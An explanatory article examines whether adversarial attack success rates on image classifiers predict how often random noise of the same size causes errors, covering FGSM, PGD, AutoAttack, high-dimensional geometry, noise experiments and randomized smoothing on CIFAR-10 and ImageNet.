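# Do Adversarial Examples Show How Often Random Noise Fools an Image Classifier?

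## Attacks, random noise and the two quantities they measure

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that very small, deliberate changes to pictures can make accurate classifiers give wrong labels. A picture changed in this way is an adversarial example, and a procedure that looks for one is an adversarial attack. The attack success rate is the share of images for which an attack finds an adversarial example within an allowed size of change.

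Pictures also change without anybody intending harm, for instance through imperfect camera sensors. Engineers who worry about such changes often run attacks anyway, and take a high attack success rate as a sign that the classifier will also handle random noise badly. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) asked whether an adversarial example gives a representative estimate of the risk from random changes of the same size or is an atypical extreme.

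### Images, norms and datasets

A classifier receives an image as a list of D numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The list is a point in a D-dimensional space, and D is called the input dimension. A perturbation δ is another list of D numbers, added to the image. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's answer changes, and the failure region of an image is the set of perturbed versions that the classifier gets wrong.

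Researchers mainly measure the size of a perturbation δ in two ways. The ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_D²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of ε = 8/255 lets an attack change every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a standard digital image. All perturbations of size ε or less form a "ball" around the image, which is a cube in the ℓ∞ case.

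Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, so D = 3,072. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest that made ImageNet a standard benchmark. The contest version has 1,000 classes and over a million training images. Its test labels are not public, so researchers normally evaluate on the 50,000 validation images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet image has D = 150,528.

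In so many dimensions, "noise of the same size as the attack" means little unless one knows the norm and how the noise was drawn. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ and at ε = 0.5 in ℓ2. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Noise drawn uniformly from within the ℓ∞ limit typically has an ℓ2 length of only about 1.0, because most values move by less than 8/255.

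### How the standard attacks search

Most attacks start from the loss J(x, y), which grows as the classifier becomes less confident that image x has its correct label y. The gradient ∇J has one entry for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes every entry in one backward pass. An attacker who has the network's parameters can therefore find, with little computation, which of thousands of tiny pixel changes would raise the loss.

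The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed moving every value by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

This would be the best possible move if the loss were a linear function of the image. Since it isn't, one large step can miss errors that several small steps would find.

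Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the small steps. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attack begins at a random point in the ball and repeats

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t, y))),

where α is the step size and Π moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. Users can run the search again from other random starts and keep the worst result. The random start and the projection are what distinguish PGD from plain repetition of FGSM, as the formulas in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) make clear.

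For MI-FGSM, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier gradients:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇J(x_t, y) / ‖∇J(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

The factor μ sets how much the attack retains of earlier gradients. With T steps of size ε/T each, the total perturbation can't exceed ε in ℓ∞. Momentum steadies the direction of the search and helps it escape poor local maxima. It also yields perturbations that transfer better to other classifiers. When Dong and colleagues built ImageNet examples against one network, Inception v3, the examples fooled another, Inception v4, 48.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the same iterative attack without momentum.

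AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them finds an adversarial example. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack needs no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified. Although the changes are random, this selection makes Square Attack a search like the others rather than a noise test.

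### Existence and probability

Write ŷ(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, and suppose it is correct, so that ŷ(x) = y. The classifier is adversarially robust at x, within ε, if

ŷ(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The condition is that no perturbation in the ball causes an error. A single failing point violates it, however little space the failures around that point take up.

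The perturbation risk at magnitude r is

ρ(x, r) = Pr[ŷ(x + η) ≠ y], where η is a random perturbation of size r.

This is the share of random perturbations of size r that cause an error. Rossolini draws each perturbation η by taking an independent Gaussian random number for each pixel value and then projecting the result onto size r. This makes every direction equally likely in ℓ2, but only approximately so in other norms.

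A classifier's probabilistic robustness is one minus its perturbation risk, usually averaged over correctly classified test images. Webb and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018, and it is now used for medical images, for example in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026). In *PRBench* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues interpret the number as a long-run frequency, the proportion of harmless perturbations in an endless series of independent draws. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses an equivalent form based on how often the network scores a wrong label at least as high as the right one.

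Some authors draw noise from the whole ball instead of from its surface. For uniform noise this makes almost no difference at these dimensions, because nearly all of the ball's volume is close to its surface. A ball with 99% of the radius has only 0.99^D of the volume, which for CIFAR-10 is about 4 parts in 100 trillion.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of "error" in use. Some researchers compare the classifier's prediction for the changed image with its prediction for the original, some with the true label of the original, and some with the true label of the changed image. All three definitions agree if the classifier labelled the original correctly and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. Comparisons of attacks with noise normally meet both conditions, because they leave out images the classifier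 already gets wrong and keep perturbations small.

An invented example shows that a perturbation that fools a classifier can exist even when random noise of the same size almost never does. An image has 100 pixel values, and a perturbation moves each value one unit up or down. The classifier multiplies each change by +1 or −1 according to a fixed pattern, adds up the results, and switches to a wrong label if the total reaches 60. An attack uses the gradient to find the pattern, moves every value in the harmful direction, and succeeds with a total of 100. Random noise instead picks each direction by a fair coin flip. It has the same size as the attack in both norms, but it reaches 60 only if at least 80 of the 100 values move in the harmful direction, which has a probability of about 5.6 in ten billion. For this image, attack success is 1 and perturbation risk is practically 0.

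Suppose instead that a total of 10 is enough to switch the label. FGSM makes the same change to the image as before and has the same success rate. But random noise now switches the label whenever at least 55 of the 100 coins are harmful, which happens about 18% of the time. The second classifier therefore fails under noise some 330 million times as often as the first. The smallest perturbation that switches the label does differ between the two classifiers, and its link to noise involves the square root of D.

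### What one quantity implies about the other

Adversarial robustness and the probability of failure under random noise are logically connected in only one direction. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) explain in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that if the perturbations a noise source can produce include no adversarial example, the probability of failure is 0. If they do include one, the probability still has to be measured. Robustness to every perturbation in the ball therefore guarantees safety from any noise confined to the ball. It gives no full guarantee against ordinary Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size and will sometimes land outside. For random inputs, robustness to every perturbation is often too strict a condition to hold, according to *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020), which is why that paper puts an upper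 bound on the probability of error instead.

Over a whole test set the connection becomes an inequality. An image without any adversarial example contributes 0 to the average perturbation risk, and any other image contributes at most 1. Hence

average perturbation risk ≤ share of images with an adversarial example.

The trouble is that nobody observes the right-hand side directly. An attack may overlook an adversarial example that exists, so

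attack success rate ≤ share of images with an adversarial example.

The attack success rate and the error rate under random noise both lie below the same unknown quantity, but either could be the larger of the two. If the attack is weak enough, random noise could fool the classifier more often than the attack does.

Weak attacks have made some classifiers look more robust than they are. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers with deterministic defences, and in 13 cases accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points below the figure in the original paper. One CIFAR-10 classifier kept an accuracy of 89.48% against one of the two PGD versions and 0% against the other. Such failures are partly numerical. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss is so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no gradient to follow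 even though adversarial examples still exist. On another classifier, Croce and Hein restored much of the attack's strength by dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction.

Stronger attacks get closer to the worst-case adversarial example but may still miss it. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based searches would not do much better on those images. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist, and wrote that with any attack "we can never be certain" of finding the most adversarial example.

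The inequality also doesn't show which of two classifiers is more robust to random noise. Wang and colleagues imagine a medical classifier that is adversarially robust on 80% of test images but often fails under random noise on the other 20%. They would prefer one that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it is adversarially robust on far fewer images and would therefore rank lower when tested with an attack.

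### Why attacks came to stand in for noise tests

The most practical reason for using attacks instead of random noise is that they take less computation. FGSM needs one gradient per image and PGD perhaps a few dozen, whereas rare failures under noise take many random draws to observe. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of probability p, a tester needs about 3/p random perturbations. If p is one in a million, that means running the classifier about three million times on a single image. Rossolini says evaluators use attacks as a surrogate because such sampling can take prohibitively long.

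The argument is weaker when the goal is an average over many images. Wang and colleagues found that one random perturbation per image was often accurate enough, because a small group of fragile images dominates the average and errors in the individual estimates cancel out. If the average risk is 1%, a single draw for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images gives a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. Sampling takes a lot of computation when the goal is to estimate the risk for one image, or a failure rate far below one in ten thousand.

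An attack success rate can be a valid upper limit on how often random noise fools a classifier, but the limit may be too high to be useful. Evaluators count an image as non-robust as soon as an attack succeeds, and a classifier that survives a deliberate search seems likely to survive random noise too. The inequality above supports this as long as the attack is strong and the noise stays within the ball. However, Dong and colleagues attacked four normally trained ImageNet networks with the iterative form of FGSM and succeeded on between 98.6% and 100% of the images. An upper limit that close to 100% rules out almost no rate of noise failure. Rossolini calls the step from attack success to noise risk "generally unjustified", because any relationship depends on the attack and on the geometry of the particular network.

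### Two early accounts of where the errors lie

The two quantities already differed in the earliest work on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method, to search for small perturbations that produced a wrong label, and found one for practically every image they tried. On MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel gave an error rate of 100%, while random Gaussian noise at 0.06 gave between 2.2% and 2.6%.

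*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit. They would have extremely low probability and yet be dense, like the rational numbers among the reals. There is a rational between any two real numbers, but a real number picked at random is almost certainly irrational. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates this with a toy classifier that separates positive from negative numbers and errs only on the rationals. It would pass any random test, even though there would be an error arbitrarily close to every test case. The paper also questions why training a deep network would produce such a strange rule.

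Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks behave in a largely linear way. Suppose a score is computed by multiplying each of n inputs by a weight and adding up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, shifting every input by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by ε·m·n. Each input still changes by only ε, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n. In an image with thousands of pixel values, changes too small to see therefore add up to a large change in the score. On this view, the direction of a perturbation matters much more than the exact point it reaches, and adversarial examples fill "broad subspaces" rather than fine pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving away from an MNIST digit in the FGSM direction, and they found long unbroken stretches of misclassification along the line. Broad subspaces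 would also explain why examples made against one network so often fool another, which fine pockets would not.

Although these regions are broad, Goodfellow and colleagues did not expect noise to land in them often, because noise with zero mean has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so its many small pushes mostly cancel out. As a control, they trained two networks on noisy images. FGSM still fooled these networks 86.2% and 90.4% of the time, about as often as it fooled a network with no such training (89.4%). Training on adversarial examples reduced the rate to 17.9%.

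On both accounts, random noise does much less harm than an attack of the same size. The invented classifier with the threshold of 60 is entirely linear and fails everywhere beyond one flat boundary, yet noise reached that broad failure region less than once in a billion draws. The accounts differ on what we can learn from an attack. If the failure region is everything beyond a flat boundary, the distance to that boundary determines the perturbation risk, and a strong attack measures that distance. If the failures are scattered pockets, the distance to the nearest one is almost no guide to how many there are or how much space they fill. Real networks could lie anywhere between these cases, so Rossolini also tests noise biased towards the direction an attack has found.

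Suppose an attack finds an adversarial example of magnitude r for an image x that the classifier classifies correctly. How large is the perturbation risk ρ(x, r) at that magnitude, in the same norm? And across images, classifiers and magnitudes, does a higher attack success rate or a smaller adversarial perturbation go along with a higher perturbation risk closely enough to predict it?

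## Geometry: what the distance to an adversarial example implies about noise

Random noise must be many times longer than an adversarial perturbation to do comparable harm, because images have so many dimensions. If the decision boundary is flat, a short formula relates the two lengths.

### Random directions in many dimensions

Suppose one arrow of length 1 points in a fixed direction in image space, such as the direction in which an attack moves an image, and a second arrow of length 1 points in a random direction. Their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, and it measures how far the random arrow extends in the fixed direction.

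We can find the typical size of the dot product by rotating the coordinates until the fixed arrow lies along the first axis. The dot product is then the first coordinate of the random arrow. The squares of the random arrow's D coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/D. A typical dot product is therefore about 1/√D in size, and it is as often negative as positive.

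For CIFAR-10, the typical dot product is 1/√3,072, or about 0.018, so a random direction is typically about one degree off perpendicular. For ImageNet, it is typically 0.15 degrees off. The chance of a dot product at least five times the typical size is below one in a million. A formula in the proofs of *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gives a looser upper bound of about 1 in 30,000.

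This is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all of the probability lies close to any set that contains at least half of it. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, describe this with α(t), the largest share of probability that can lie more than a distance t from such a set. On a high-dimensional sphere, α(t) falls exponentially as t grows, so if the set is one hemisphere, almost all of the other lies in a thin band next to it.

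### The error rate beyond a flat boundary

In the half-space model, the failure region is everything beyond one flat boundary at distance d from the image. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The part of the noise that runs parallel to the boundary can't cause an error, however large it is. Only the part that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, whatever the input dimension. The classifier errs when this number exceeds d, so

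error rate = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. The whole noise vector is much longer than σ. It has D entries whose squares average σ², so its length is about σ√D. Writing r for that length gives an approximate formula for the perturbation risk:

ρ(x, r) ≈ Φ(−d√D / r).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example for CIFAR-10. Suppose a classifier with a flat boundary gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the image. The noise has a length of about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, which is 24 times that distance. With the same σ and error rate on ImageNet, the nearest error is still 0.23 away, but the noise has a length of about 39, which is 167 times the distance.

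The ratio changes surprisingly little with the error rate. The formula gives these noise lengths, as multiples of the distance to the boundary:

| Error rate under noise | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 43 | 303 |
| 1% | 24 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 126 |
| One in a million | 12 | 82 |

Noise of length d can at most touch the boundary. On CIFAR-10, noise of length 2d crosses it less than once in 10^190 draws. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved the general result in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They showed that, for a flat boundary, the chance that random noise reveals a nearby error shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. They note that the gap between noise and attacks disappears if the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. But such a classifier would be extremely sensitive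 to any small change.

The formula's prediction is very sensitive to errors in the distance an attack finds. If that distance is 20% too large, the predicted error rate in the CIFAR-10 example drops from 1% to 0.26%. If it is twice the true distance, the predicted rate falls to under two in a million.

### Attacks within a random subspace

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed the √D gap for linear classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues extended it to networks with curved boundaries and to perturbations that are partly random and partly chosen. They pick a random m-dimensional subspace and search it for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. When m = 1, the search is limited to one random line, and when m = D, it covers the whole input space, as an ordinary attack does.

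For a flat boundary, the smallest perturbation inside the subspace has a length of about

√(D/m) · d.

The reason is again that the direction straight to the boundary has only a fraction √(m/D) of its length inside a random m-dimensional subspace, so a perturbation confined to the subspace moves toward the boundary by at most that fraction of its length. If m is 1% of D, the perturbation needs to be only ten times as long as an unrestricted one. A perturbation can therefore be almost entirely random and still fool the classifier at a small size, provided that an attacker controls the small part that isn't.

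The exact theorem puts the length between √ζ₁ and √ζ₂ times √(D/m) · d, where

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/τ)/m) + 2 ln(1/τ)/m)

ζ₂ = 1 / max(τ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − τ^(2/m)))).

For a classifier with L classes, the bounds hold with probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)τ, so a smaller τ gives more certainty but wider bounds. At τ = 0.05 and m = 250, the two factors are about 0.90 and 1.13, so the bounds are tight. At m = 1, they are about 0.31 and 33. Some of that width is unavoidable, because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and cross it only very far away.

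For a curved boundary, Fawzi and colleagues measure the bending by fitting balls against it. Let q be the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at every point and on both sides without crossing it. A flat boundary has an infinite q. In the case of two classes, the √(D/m) law survives if

d/q ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/D).

With more classes, the condition has to hold for each class whose boundary is close enough to matter. The length then lies between 0.875√ζ₁ and 1.45√ζ₂ times √(D/m) · d, with probability above 1 − 4(L + 2)τ. The condition applies to the boundary between each pair of classes, so it does not include the sharp corners where three classes meet, which have infinite curvature even for a linear classifier.

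This condition is much harder to meet for pure noise than for partly chosen perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with τ = 0.05, q must be at least 79 times the distance to the boundary when m = 250, but about 17 million times when m = 1. The law may well hold without the condition, which is only sufficient, but nobody could verify that a real network's boundary is that flat.

The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. For 1,000 images per network, Fawzi and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation with and without restricting it to a random subspace. They then divided the ratio of the restricted length to the unrestricted length by √(D/m), which would give 1 if the theory fit perfectly.

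| Network and dataset | m = D/4 | m = D/100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The fit is very good. But even the smallest subspaces had about 1,500 dimensions on ImageNet and 31 on CIFAR-10, and an attacker searched them. The table is therefore good evidence about attacks restricted to a subspace, but weaker evidence about random noise, which involves no search. Fawzi and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices of image space, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except at the corners between classes.

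### Noise in other norms

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, tested noise directly. They compared the smallest adversarial perturbation in a given ℓp norm with the size at which uniform noise from the ball of that norm causes a set share of errors. Let w be an arrow perpendicular to the boundary, whose entries give the influence of each pixel value on the decision. For a linear classifier the ratio of the two sizes is, up to a constant,

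D^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂, with 1/p + 1/p′ = 1.

In ℓ2 this factor equals √D for every classifier. In ℓ∞ it depends on how many pixels the classifier uses. If the decision depends on one pixel value, the factor is 1, and noise with twice the range of the smallest attack changes the label a quarter of the time. If all pixel values matter equally, the factor is √D, and for a randomly chosen w it is about 0.80√D.

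In the randomly chosen case, a CIFAR-10 classifier reaches a 1% error rate only when the noise limit is about 33 times the size of the smallest ℓ∞ attack. If that attack has the usual size of 8/255, the noise limit would exceed the whole brightness range. With a limit of 8/255, uniform noise would practically never cause an error.

The same analysis holds for a curved boundary that fits between two parallel planes close to each other. Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant on a linear MNIST classifier and used it unchanged to predict the behaviour of VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images. The predictions for a 1.5% error rate were accurate for every p they tried. They also predicted how coarsely one can round an image's brightness values before VGG-19 changes its answer. As predicted, most of 8,000 ImageNet images kept their label when these values were rounded to as few as 3 bits.

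For Gaussian noise whose strength differs between directions, described by a covariance matrix Σ, the factor becomes ‖w‖₂ / ‖√Σ w‖₂. It falls well below √D if the noise is strong in the directions that matter to the classifier. To test this, Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 images. The ratio mostly stayed between the predicted limits of ½√D and 2√D, but it rose above them for images with many white pixels, probably because white pixels are often background and have little effect on the classifier's output. The √D gap therefore applies to noise that is unrelated to the classifier's decision, and noise from a real camera fault may be related to it.

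### Errors in noise and errors under attack

Ford and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close to images, given how often the same networks fail in noise. For each test image, they looked for the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ from the image.

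They ran this comparison on three CIFAR-10 networks: one with ordinary training, one trained on noisy images, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. On ImageNet they used Inception v3, trained with and without noise. Most results were close to the flat-boundary line. But each plotted point was the median of 50 images, so the agreement is better established for groups of images than for single ones. The search also stopped at a distance of 1.

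The adversarially trained network departed most from the line. The nearest errors PGD found were further away than the network's error rate in noise would imply. Either the boundary is curved there or PGD missed closer errors. In both cases, using the PGD distance in the half-space formula would have underestimated how often noise fools the network.

Slices through image space gave similar results, with one complication. In one slice through an ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise at σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the poodle region had a flat boundary, the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack, which looks for one particular wrong label, found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the indri region also had a flat boundary, 38% of noisy copies would land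 in it, but an evaluator who knew only the distance of 0.024 couldn't tell whether the boundary was flat.

#### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that needs no assumption about the boundary. Let μ be the probability that Gaussian noise around an image lands in the failure region, with μ below one half. Take many noisy copies and measure the distance from each to its nearest error. Then

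median distance ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The two sides are equal if the failure region is a half-space. Of all regions with a given probability, the half-space is the one that gains the least when it grows by a fixed margin, so it leaves the most noisy images far from any error. A region of any other shape comes closer to more of them.

With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images must therefore have an error within 0.23. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance with PGD, starting from 1,000 noisy copies of each image. For all five networks, it was already close to the limit, so making them more robust on noisy images would mainly require reducing their error rate in noise. At σ = 0.6, keeping the median distance above 5 would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

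The inequality shows that errors under noise imply adversarial examples, but the converse does not hold, because the nearest error may lie in a small region that noise hardly ever reaches. The theorem also concerns the neighbourhood of noisy images, whereas an attack normally starts from the clean image.

Other theorems apply concentration of measure to the images instead of to noise. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves that if the distribution of test images is concentrated, any classifier with a constant error rate has errors near most images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested such assumptions on pictures of seeds and food and on AI-generated images, each at several resolutions. They found that the share of image space each class fills shrinks at least exponentially with the dimension, so a leading theorem of this type implies nothing at realistic perturbation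 sizes. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had likewise concluded that concentration can't be the only cause of adversarial examples.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues nevertheless found that attacks became easier at higher resolution, meaning that they required a smaller mean squared change per pixel value. The researchers leave the cause open. To fool one network on 90% of the seed images, PGD needed a tenth as much mean squared change at 400 by 400 pixels as at 64 by 64. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total length of the perturbation roughly doubled, from about 0.15 to 0.29. If the boundary is flat, that network tolerates more noise per pixel value at high resolution, even though an attacker needs a smaller change per pixel value.

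#### Training on noise, training on attacks

If errors on noisy images and adversarial errors come from the same nearby boundary, moving that boundary away should reduce both. Ford and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training on noisy images and adversarial training each increased both the amount of noise the classifier could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training increased the tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more.

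The benefit extended to some other kinds of image corruption but not all. Averaged over a standard set of corruptions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.3% for the ordinary network, 80.9% after adversarial training and 81.2% after training with mild noise. Under the most severe loss of contrast, however, the adversarially trained network was only 55% accurate, compared with 86% for the ordinary one. Training on noise didn't eliminate errors on noisy images. A network trained at σ = 0.15 was 99.9% accurate on noisy training images but 77.5% accurate on noisy test images.

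Noise tests also exposed defences that didn't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published methods for ImageNet, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input. Other researchers had already shown that these methods obstruct the gradients an attack follows without removing the adversarial examples. None of the methods improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Testing them with only a weak attack would have made them seem to improve both kinds of robustness when they improved neither, but a simple noise test would have given reason for doubt.

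MNIST was the exception. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small ℓ∞ attacks, but Ford and colleagues found that it handled most noise worse than an ordinary network:

| Noise on MNIST digits | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise | 81.4% | 27.5% |

The figures are accuracies. The network appears to have learned to turn each grey value into black or white at a threshold. This removes small changes, but a change that crosses the threshold has its full effect, so the response is far from linear. Anyone who used attacks to choose between these two networks would have picked the one that fails more often in noise. This is only one unusually simple dataset, but it shows that networks can rank differently under attack than in noise.

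### One failure region, two distances

Ford and colleagues call adversarial examples a "natural consequence" of errors in noise in their paper's title, and they argue that the two are one phenomenon. This is compatible with Rossolini's view that attacks are a poor guide to random changes of the same size, because the two claims are about different amounts of noise. In the CIFAR-10 example, Ford and colleagues connect an adversarial example at distance 0.23 with noise of length 5.5. Rossolini's claim would apply to noise of length 0.23, for which the half-space formula gives a risk of practically zero.

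Both can be right about the same classifier. The attack and the noise may reach the same failure region, the attack by the shortest route and the noise by a much longer one, nearly parallel to the region's boundary. The adversarial example is then informative about noise many times larger than the adversarial perturbation, but using it to judge noise of the same size would greatly overestimate the danger. Trials with random noise of that size can test for this overestimate directly.

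This also means that an attack might rank images or classifiers correctly by risk and still be useless for estimating that risk. If boundaries are flat, a smaller adversarial distance always means a higher risk at any given σ. But when the noise is as small as the adversarial perturbation, all of these risks may be too small to observe or matter.

### From accuracy in noise to a guaranteed radius

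Randomized smoothing allows the reverse inference, from accuracy in noise to protection against attacks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier g from any classifier f. To label an image, g makes many copies, adds separate Gaussian noise to each, runs f on them and returns the most common label.

Suppose f gives the most common label with probability p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same label for every perturbation shorter than

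R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes this becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof is based on the worst classifier f that is consistent with the observed p_A. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the noisy copies also move by δ. The share of copies with the original label falls the most if f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and it then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). As long as this value is above one half, the majority label can't change for any f consistent with p_A.

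If f is 99% accurate in noise at σ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.23, which equals the distance to the nearest error in the half-space example, where the boundary was flat. The guarantee applies to the majority vote g and holds for a boundary of any shape. The original f may have an adversarial example very close to the image without affecting the guarantee, because a few wrong votes don't change a majority. The classifiers f and g are the same, with the same distance to the boundary, only if f is linear and has two classes.

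On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of test images against all perturbations up to 0.5 in ℓ2, and for 37% up to 1.0. For the first figure they used noise with σ = 0.25, which has a length of about 97, nearly 200 times the guaranteed radius. They drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image. Larger radii require more copies, and certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence would take about 100,000 even if f classified every copy correctly. *LipNeXt* (2026) objects to the amount of computation and to the remaining chance, typically below 0.1%, that a certificate is wrong.

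Recent work has raised the certified accuracy. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. They certified 60.6% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0. A pretrained system with noise fixed at σ = 0.5 certified more images at those two radii (64.4% and 52.4%) but none at 2.0, where the adaptive method certified 17.0%.

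The inference also depends on counting every noisy copy. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) consider systems that discard some copies, for instance those on which the network is unsure, and take the vote among the rest. If a system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the remainder agree, the agreeing copies make up only 9% of the total. In one of their examples, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10. Khilji and colleagues prove that agreement among the remaining copies does not by itself guarantee any positive radius.

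Evaluators have nothing comparable for inferring how f behaves in noise from attacks on f. Even with a proof that the nearest error lies at distance d, the error rate in noise of length 24d could be anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%.

### Curved boundaries and several failure regions

Even very slight curvature can make the half-space formula inaccurate, because the noise perturbation is so much longer than the adversarial one. Suppose the boundary is part of a huge sphere of radius q that encloses the image. A perturbation of length r that starts out parallel to the nearest part of the boundary gets closer to the boundary by about r²/(2q), because the boundary curves toward it. The noise then has about the same effect as if the boundary were flat and at a distance of d − r²/(2q) instead of d. If the boundary curves away from the image, the effective distance is about d + r²/(2q).

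For the CIFAR-10 example, with r = 24d, let q be 1,000 times d. The boundary would look flat on the scale of the attack, but the error rate in noise rises from 1% to 4.8% if the boundary curves around the image, and falls to 0.14% if it curves away. When q is about 280 times d and the boundary curves around the image, the classifier gets half of all noisy copies wrong. The adversarial distance is d in every case. Two-dimensional slices reveal little of this curvature, since curvature too slight to see in any one slice adds up over thousands of directions.

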